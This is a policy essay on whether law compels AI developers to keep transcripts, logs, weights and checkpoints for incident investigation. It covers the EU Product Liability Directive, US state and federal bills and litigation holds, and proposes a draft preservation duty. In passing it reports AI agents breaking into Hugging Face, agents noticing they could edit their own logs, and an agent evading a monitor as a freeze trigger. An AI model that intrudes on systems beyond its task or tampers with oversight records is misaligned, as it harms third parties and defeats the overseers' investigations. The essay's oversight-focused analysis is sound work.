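The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives people injured by software better access to evidence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects whether or not they were negligent. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside a commercial activity.

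Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order should be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

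If an AI agent deleted someone's family photographs and the developer refused to hand over the transcript, the court would presume that the agent was defective unless the developer proved otherwise.

However, the directive doesn't require manufacturers to keep anything before a dispute. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that had already deleted its logs under a routine schedule could argue that it had nothing to disclose. National courts will have to decide whether the presumption applies then. Claimants can also sue long after a six-month retention period for logs has ended. They generally have three years from learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, within an outer limit of ten years, or 25 for some slow-developing injuries.

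The directive helps only individuals who suffer certain kinds of harm, such as death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of data they don't use for work, so Hugging Face couldn't use it to get OpenAI's transcripts. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

### State laws in the United States

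State laws focus on what large developers publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they manage serious risks. Record-keeping duties largely follow from this focus on publication, so they apply to documents rather than models.

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that removes confidential passages from a document before publishing it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no similar rule for transcripts, weights or checkpoints.

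California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The listed violations include failing to publish a required document, making false statements and failing to report an incident, but not failing to keep the unredacted text.

Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which must explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company whose framework promises to preserve the weights and logs after an incident could be penalized for deleting them. This gives companies a reason not to make that promise, since without it they don't risk the penalty.

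New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Those records would have helped an investigator find out whether earlier tests had missed a warning sign. The final version follows California's text much more closely, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The final version allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

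Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law should encourage better records because auditors need something to inspect. But an annual audit checks whether a company follows its procedures, and it isn't timed to incidents, so the container an agent ran in could disappear months before the auditor arrives.

### The bills before Congress

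None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed on record-keeping is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill has three tiers of developer, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The basic tier covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Large developers also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

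The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, found that a June draft didn't require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers, which the July bill includes.

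#### What the FRONTIER Act would preserve

The July text would require developers to keep three types of record:

- Large developers would keep each annual audit report for as long as they have a frontier model in use, plus five years.
- Any frontier developer that redacts a published report would keep the redacted information for at least five years.
- Very large developers, and the independent organisations that assess them, would each keep the assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

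The duty to keep supporting materials is the most promising one for a root-cause investigation. A Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any serious limits on that access. Transcripts the assessor relied on, or a checkpoint it tested, could count as supporting materials. The assessor would keep its own copy, so investigators would not depend entirely on the company under investigation for evidence.

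But the duty would begin with an assessment rather than the incident, so a developer could delete a checkpoint before anyone ordered the assessment or before the assessor knew to ask for it. The bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for several failures by very large developers, including refusing access, but not for failing to keep supporting materials. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance, but that would do little good after the files were deleted.

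The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension might stop researchers from running the model to find out what had gone wrong, much as OpenAI's lockdown did in July. But the Secretary could limit an order to particular people or purposes, so it could exempt investigators.

Large developers would pay an annual registration fee that covers only the cost of running the register. Each developer would hire its own assessor from those the government had licensed. This would give the government some control over who is qualified, but it would not create a fund for investigations or let the government choose the assessor in each case.

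OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess AI developers' work.

#### The newer proposals

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients explained. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

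Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

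Evaluators already working inside a company could help greatly after an incident because they would know which systems held the evidence. Liability would give developers another reason to expect lawsuits and keep records. However, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. The comparison of the three bills by Hashim and colleagues covers testing, approval and emergency powers, but mentions neither a duty to preserve evidence nor an investigation fee in any of them.

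Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors may start work before any of these laws is in place and before Congress has settled what records developers should keep.

A separate bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would partly replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, which couldn't compel evidence. To improve much on METR's position at OpenAI, the new board would need the power to compel evidence and a way to stop its deletion immediately.

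### Litigation holds

US law already requires a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant information. The company's lawyers usually send staff a litigation hold, an instruction to suspend routine deletion and save particular records. For an AI developer, the duty can cover model weights and checkpoints, regardless of how much computing the developer used in training.

Once OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which had already gone to the FBI, a lawsuit was easy to foresee. Deleting the models or transcripts after that would have been legally dangerous even without a law on AI incidents.

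Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties when a party loses electronic information it should have kept. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

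Losing records through carelessness carries a much lighter penalty than destroying them deliberately, and intent is hard to prove when software deletes files automatically. Under federal criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 1519), anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started.

The duty to preserve evidence has two large gaps for AI incidents. It doesn't arise after a near miss that gives nobody grounds to sue, and a company that doesn't expect a lawsuit can generally delete its records on a routine schedule. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days and discovers an incident 40 days after it happened may have broken no duty by deleting them.

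### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court imposed a very broad legal hold on OpenAI in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and other news organisations brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work.

OpenAI normally deleted conversations within 30 days of a user's request. The news organisations argued that these deletions were destroying evidence, and that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until the court decided otherwise.

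The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT and many business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. It applied only going forward, so it couldn't recover conversations OpenAI had already deleted.

OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises to users, who share medical, legal and personal problems with ChatGPT. It also argued that the plaintiffs were speculating about what the deleted chats contained. OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Judge Wang rejected the comparison because the order required a private company to retain data for a limited purpose and didn't give it to the government.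 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep saving newly deleted chats, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. The duty ended as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the news organisations had identified.

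The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

The case shows that a court can make an AI company keep an enormous amount of data, and that the company can comply. It also shows the problem with waiting until a dispute begins to decide what to keep. Nobody could tell which deleted chats mattered, so the court ordered the company to keep nearly all of them, and people with no connection to the lawsuit lost control over their own conversations.

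The privacy objection would be much weaker in the summer's two main cases, because the transcripts came from the developers' own tests. A court could order a developer to keep those transcripts and one set of weights without affecting the records of millions of users.

### Which evidence each rule covers

A litigation hold is the only rule here that clearly requires a company to keep relevant weights and checkpoints. Article 73 of the AI Act may delay some changes to a model, and the FRONTIER Act might preserve a checkpoint that an assessor had used. The other rules mainly protect documents about the model:

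| Rule | Logs and transcripts | Reports and documentation | Weights and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | At least 6 months | 10 years | No duty to keep copies, but investigators can't alter the system before informing authorities |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Only what the developer gathers for the incident file, for 5 years | 5 to 10 years | Descriptions only |
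| EU Product Liability Directive | If a court orders disclosure and they still exist | Same | Same |
| California's SB 53 | No | Unredacted information, 5 years | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Similar to California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Only indirectly, through audits | Material for annual audits | No express duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Only as supporting material for an assessment, 5 years | At least 5 years | Only as supporting material for an assessment |
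| US litigation hold | If relevant to an expected or current lawsuit | Same | Same |

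## Designing a duty to preserve evidence

A litigation hold protects weights and logs only once a company expects a lawsuit, which may be months after an incident or never. A law could instead require developers to keep specified artifacts from the start. Whether such a duty is worthwhile depends largely on what developers would have to keep, for how long, and who could have access to it.

### The case for compulsion

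Apart from full training checkpoints, this evidence costs a large developer very little to store. Most of it is impossible to recreate. A deleted transcript is lost permanently, and repeating the training would produce a different model.

When the developer decides which records to keep, it also knows that victims and regulators may use them against it. The developer may save money in court if the cause of an incident stays unknown, and routine deletion is enough to keep the cause unknown.

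*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how companies demand that claimants justify their requests for evidence, which claimants often can't do without seeing the evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 disputes it surveyed over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. An audit of a similar program, FST, found that it left out weakly informative parts of the DNA, an undocumented choice that could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty. The auditors could find this only because a court had ordered disclosure and the code still existed. A claimant in an AI case might win a disclosure order after the developer has already deleted the model.

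Engineers also need old versions of a model, because the final weights alone don't show when in training its behavior changed. Anthropic tested copies of Opus 5 from early, midway and late in reinforcement learning. The average score for biased reasoning, where 1 is best, fell from about 4.4 to 1.9 between the first two copies and then hardly changed. An engineer looking for what improved the model can therefore start with the first half of that training.

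*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the first goal of AI regulation should be to produce evidence of AI's risks. The paper is responding to some people's view that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating.

### The case against, and some replies

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If a law requires companies to keep those conversations, hackers, divorce lawyers and the police could get hold of them, as ChatGPT's users feared when a court ordered OpenAI to save their deleted chats. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on identifying people in data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

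The best reply is to treat customers' conversations differently from the developer's own tests, which contain few private details. For customers, Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that developers extend if someone needs to investigate. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping business customers' data for 30 days, or up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. They would also keep logs longer when an agent makes financial decisions or can spend a user's money. With a 30-day default, some incidents will still come to light after the evidence has been deleted. That seems acceptable for ordinary chat, but less so for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

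Theft is at least as serious a worry. Every extra copy of a frontier model's weights gives thieves another target, and an early checkpoint may be more dangerous than the finished model because its safety training is incomplete. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights. If an archive raised the yearly chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points, and a theft would do $1 billion of harm, the expected cost would be $1 million a year, about three times the cost of storing a hundred full checkpoints.

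An encrypted checkpoint on a disconnected machine is much harder to steal than the copies that serve customers, which have to be readable in the memory of many computers. But some risk of theft remains, so a law should require developers to keep a limited selection of checkpoints rather than all of them.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to preservation, because files can be preserved without anyone reading them. Cen and colleagues argue that when someone does ask for access, one kind can often replace another. For example, a claimant who can send the model enough questions and read the relevant logs may not need the weights. However, the developer can offer that substitute only if it still has the model.

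Small developers would struggle most with the fixed cost of building a secure logging system. The law could require them to keep only ordinary logs and final weights, while the largest companies would also have to keep training checkpoints and place evidence in outside custody. This would leave a gap, because a ten-person company can run a dangerous agent and would be exempt from the stricter requirements.

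Staff may also stop writing down their doubts if they know a court could read them years later. A law could limit this effect by covering approvals, configuration changes and security alerts but not everyday chat. This would only partly help, because the most useful evidence of what people knew is often in the chat, and no law can make employees write down what they would rather say in person.

Finally, developers could end up storing huge amounts of data that nobody can interpret. METR barely had time to use some of its own analysis, and tools for reading a model's internal activity remain unreliable. But evidence can become more useful with age. Police laboratories have solved old crimes by testing samples collected before DNA profiling existed, and reading transcripts has become much cheaper since METR's inquiry. This is a good argument for keeping small files such as transcripts and weights,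 but a weaker one for keeping a hundred full checkpoints.

### What companies and researchers have proposed

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic called this "small and low-cost". Its reasons included research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own, but not the investigation of incidents. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, in January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

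The promise doesn't cover logs, training data or checkpoints from partway through training, and it gives outsiders no access. It also doesn't clearly cover two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model and the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. Anthropic evidently kept that checkpoint anyway. In September, Anthropic reported asking the model about the systems the model had attacked in January, and 79% of the answers described those systems as built for the exercise.

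Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Otherwise, a person harmed by a bankrupt developer's model would have no weights to examine.

Researchers have concentrated on recording what agents do. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which cites the Hugging Face attack, proposes recording critical steps outside any environment the agents can influence. These steps include messages between agents, tool use and human approvals. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents realised they could edit the logs in their own containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative version.

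*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that captures what an agent sends over the network and seals each run for replay and comparison with other runs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) deals with who controls the recorder. It compares an ordinary agent log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts both with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. It proposes adding a signed measurement from a secure chip so that an outsider could check which software produced the log.

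These designs would make it harder for an agent or its operator to falsify a record, but if the model runs on another company's servers, only that company can preserve it.

### Which artifacts to keep

A sensible list of evidence to preserve starts from what investigators need to do. The Decoder reported that METR wants to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or examine the environments, and interview staff. It also wants to search the training data with classifiers and, for the most thorough inquiries, retrain models without parts of that data.

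Developers would have to keep the exact inputs and outputs of each agent, with timestamps, and snapshots of its files. They would also have to keep the weights of any checkpoint that acted as an agent outside training, some checkpoints saved during training, and the training tasks with their grading records.

The scaffolding is easy to overlook when preserving evidence. In the January incident, Claude accidentally cut off its own target by assigning it an address that another machine was using. Claude tried to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. An engineer can see the failure in the transcript but needs the software and its settings to find out why it happened.

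### When the duty starts and how long it lasts

The developer would keep basic records of every run for a short, fixed period and suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. Routine records are necessary because a duty that began only after an incident would come too late for a container that resets every few hours. Deleting them after a fixed period would limit the privacy and security problems described above, which would arise if the developer preserved everything forever.

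The freeze should start even if no harm has occurred or the cause is uncertain. Suitable triggers include an agent reaching a system outside its task, an agent evading a monitor, and a credible outside complaint. Software could start the freeze automatically and keep it in place until a named employee reviews the alert. A false alarm would mean only a few extra days of storage.

Twelve months is a reasonable routine retention period for records of tests and training, since Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Developers should keep a model's final weights until some time after it goes out of use. US drug manufacturers follow a similar rule. They keep a sample of each batch until a year after it expires, usually enough to repeat the required tests twice.

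### Who holds the copies and who may open them

A developer that holds the only copy of the evidence can lose or alter it, but storing every developer's weights with a government agency gives thieves a single target. Normally, the developer could keep the files and regularly send only their fingerprints to an outside custodian. After a serious incident, it would deposit an encrypted copy in a sealed facility, an arrangement called escrow.

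No single party needs to hold the decryption key. Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line:

*y* = 7 + 3*x*

The developer receives the point (1, 10), a public investigator (2, 13), and an independent custodian (3, 16). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, which is the line's value where *x* is 0. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

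The investigator and custodian could then open the copy together without the developer's consent, but neither could open it alone. The copy could still be decrypted if one share were lost. Splitting the key doesn't protect the weights after decryption, so investigators should run them only inside the sealed facility.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that access to technical evidence about AI systems should depend on the recipient's role and the material's sensitivity, and that a provider should not be able to avoid scrutiny just by calling something sensitive. It also cites a proposal from The Future Society, a nonprofit, for a legal right to access incident data. A public investigator could see everything relevant, while a victim would receive the parts of the transcript about its own systems. Anyone else would need a court order. The investigator should also have to report the findings,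 because the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report the results of their own investigations, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

### If evidence is missing

A fixed fine may not stop a company from deleting a log that could cost it far more in court. If the fine is $1 million and the log would prove a $50 million claim, deletion may still be worth the risk. A court can reduce this incentive by presuming that the missing log supported the claim. The company could avoid the presumption by showing that it took reasonable care, but it would still pay for the extra work caused by the missing log.

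But a presumption only determines who pays. Engineers still need complete records to find and repair the fault, so inspectors should check for gaps before an incident occurs. They could pick runs at random and ask the developer for the complete files. If 5% of runs had incomplete records, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time.

### Borrowed models and open weights

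Many companies build products on a model they can't inspect. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common position for investigators, and the one where incidents are most often first detected. If the provider has changed the model since the incident, running it again is a new experiment, as *NovaFabric* puts it. Suing may not help much. Cen and colleagues note that a developer has stronger protection against demands for evidence when it isn't a party to the case.

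The provider should therefore attach a signed version number to every response. After an incident, the company could send a freeze notice listing the affected responses, and the provider would have to keep the matching weights, server settings and any logs it had. Customers whose agreements say the provider stores none of their data would have to keep their own transcripts if they wanted a later investigation.

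Open-weight models need almost the opposite arrangement, because anyone can test the published weights but the developer can't log what strangers do with them. The developer should keep its training records and deposit a copy of the weights, with their fingerprint, in a public archive in case websites stop hosting the model. Whoever runs the model as an agent should keep the logs and any modified weights. Criminals will ignore this rule, but if police seize a computer, they can use the fingerprint to check whether the criminal was running the published version.

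### When keeping checkpoints pays

Keeping evidence pays if the chance of needing it, *p*, multiplied by the value of being able to establish the cause, *V*, is greater than the cost of keeping it, *C*:

*p* × *V* > *C*

A hundred full checkpoints cost $336,000 a year at the storage prices assumed earlier. With a 2% yearly chance of needing them, keeping them pays if being able to establish the cause is worth more than $336,000 / 0.02, or $16.8 million. Cheaper evidence has a much lower threshold:

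| What the developer keeps for a year | Cost | Break-even value at a 2% chance of need |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights of one model | $480 | $24,000 |
| 481 million transcripts | $11,520 | $576,000 |
| Weights only, from 100 checkpoints | $48,000 | $2.4 million |
| Every tenth checkpoint in full, weights of the rest | $76,800 | $3.8 million |
| 100 full checkpoints | $336,000 | $16.8 million |

The 2% is a guess. At 0.5%, the threshold for full checkpoints rises to $67.2 million, and at 10% it falls to $3.4 million.

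The value also has to be net of the investigation's cost. If investigators would use the checkpoints for the retraining inquiry estimated earlier, which costs about $23.9 million without storage, the answer has to be worth about $40.7 million in total. Including the $1 million a year for the risk of theft raises the threshold by $50 million. Security therefore matters far more than disk space in deciding how many full checkpoints to keep.

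The calculation also supports making preservation compulsory. If a developer receives only a fifth of the value of finding a cause, and the rest goes to victims and competitors, the developer will voluntarily keep the full checkpoints only if the total value exceeds $84 million. If the total is between $16.8 million and $84 million, keeping them is worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

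Keeping every tenth checkpoint in full is a good compromise, because investigators could still restart training reasonably close to the point they wanted.

### A draft duty, applied to both cases

A law for developers above California's thresholds for computing and revenue might require them to:

1. Record every input, output and action of an agent that can run code or use a network, with the time, in a store the agent can't alter. Index every run.
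2. Save an agent's files before each container reset, log when agents start and stop, and back up daily any storage that several agents can write to.
3. Keep these records for twelve months for tests and training, and 30 days for customers' use, or longer for high-risk uses.
4. Keep the weights of each checkpoint that acts as an agent outside training until a year after its last use. Keep a hundred checkpoints from each major training run for the same period, ten of them in full, with the training tasks and grading records.
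5. Keep each test environment's settings and the approvals behind them for twelve months, and require contractors to do the same.
6. Freeze all relevant records within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, until an independent investigator releases them.
7. Send fingerprints of the files to an outside custodian every week, and place a working copy of the model in escrow after a serious incident.

In OpenAI's case, the freeze would have applied from 5 July, when responders revoked the agents' credentials without yet understanding the message board. With access to the preserved files, METR could have filled most of the gaps in its evidence:

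| What METR lacked | What the duty would have provided |
|---|---|
| Almost all transcripts from before the store's replacement on 6 July | Transcripts and daily backups of the old message board |
| Exact times of agents' actions | A time recorded with every action |
| Activity erased by container resets | A copy made outside the container as it happened |
| Assurance that nobody had edited the message board before 20 July | Earlier backups with fingerprints |
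| The reason many agents stopped on 12 July | Logs from the software that stops agents |
| Any way to question the main model | A working copy in a sealed facility |
| The origin of the behaviour in training | Checkpoints, training tasks and grading records |

The last row would have helped only if METR had been free to ask about training, which its agreement with OpenAI ruled out. The duty also wouldn't have alerted anyone to the attack sooner; OpenAI needed better monitoring for that.

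Anthropic had already kept much of what the duty would require, so it would have gained less from it. Its re-runs used another Claude model to invent the results of commands. Snapshots of the containers would have let it use the original files and programs, though not the live internet as it was in the spring. Records from Irregular, the contractor, could show what each company told the other about internet access. Neither company has published that exchange.

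Outside investigators would have gained more. They could have tested both versions of Mythos 5 and found out whether the better-behaved branch in Anthropic's comparison was the first version or a later model. They could also have restarted training from the shared checkpoint, if someone had paid for the chips.

With the index, Anthropic might have found the January incident in July, when its search left out the batch of transcripts that contained it. At 100 bytes per entry, an index of 481 million runs would be 48 GB and cost about a dollar a month to store.
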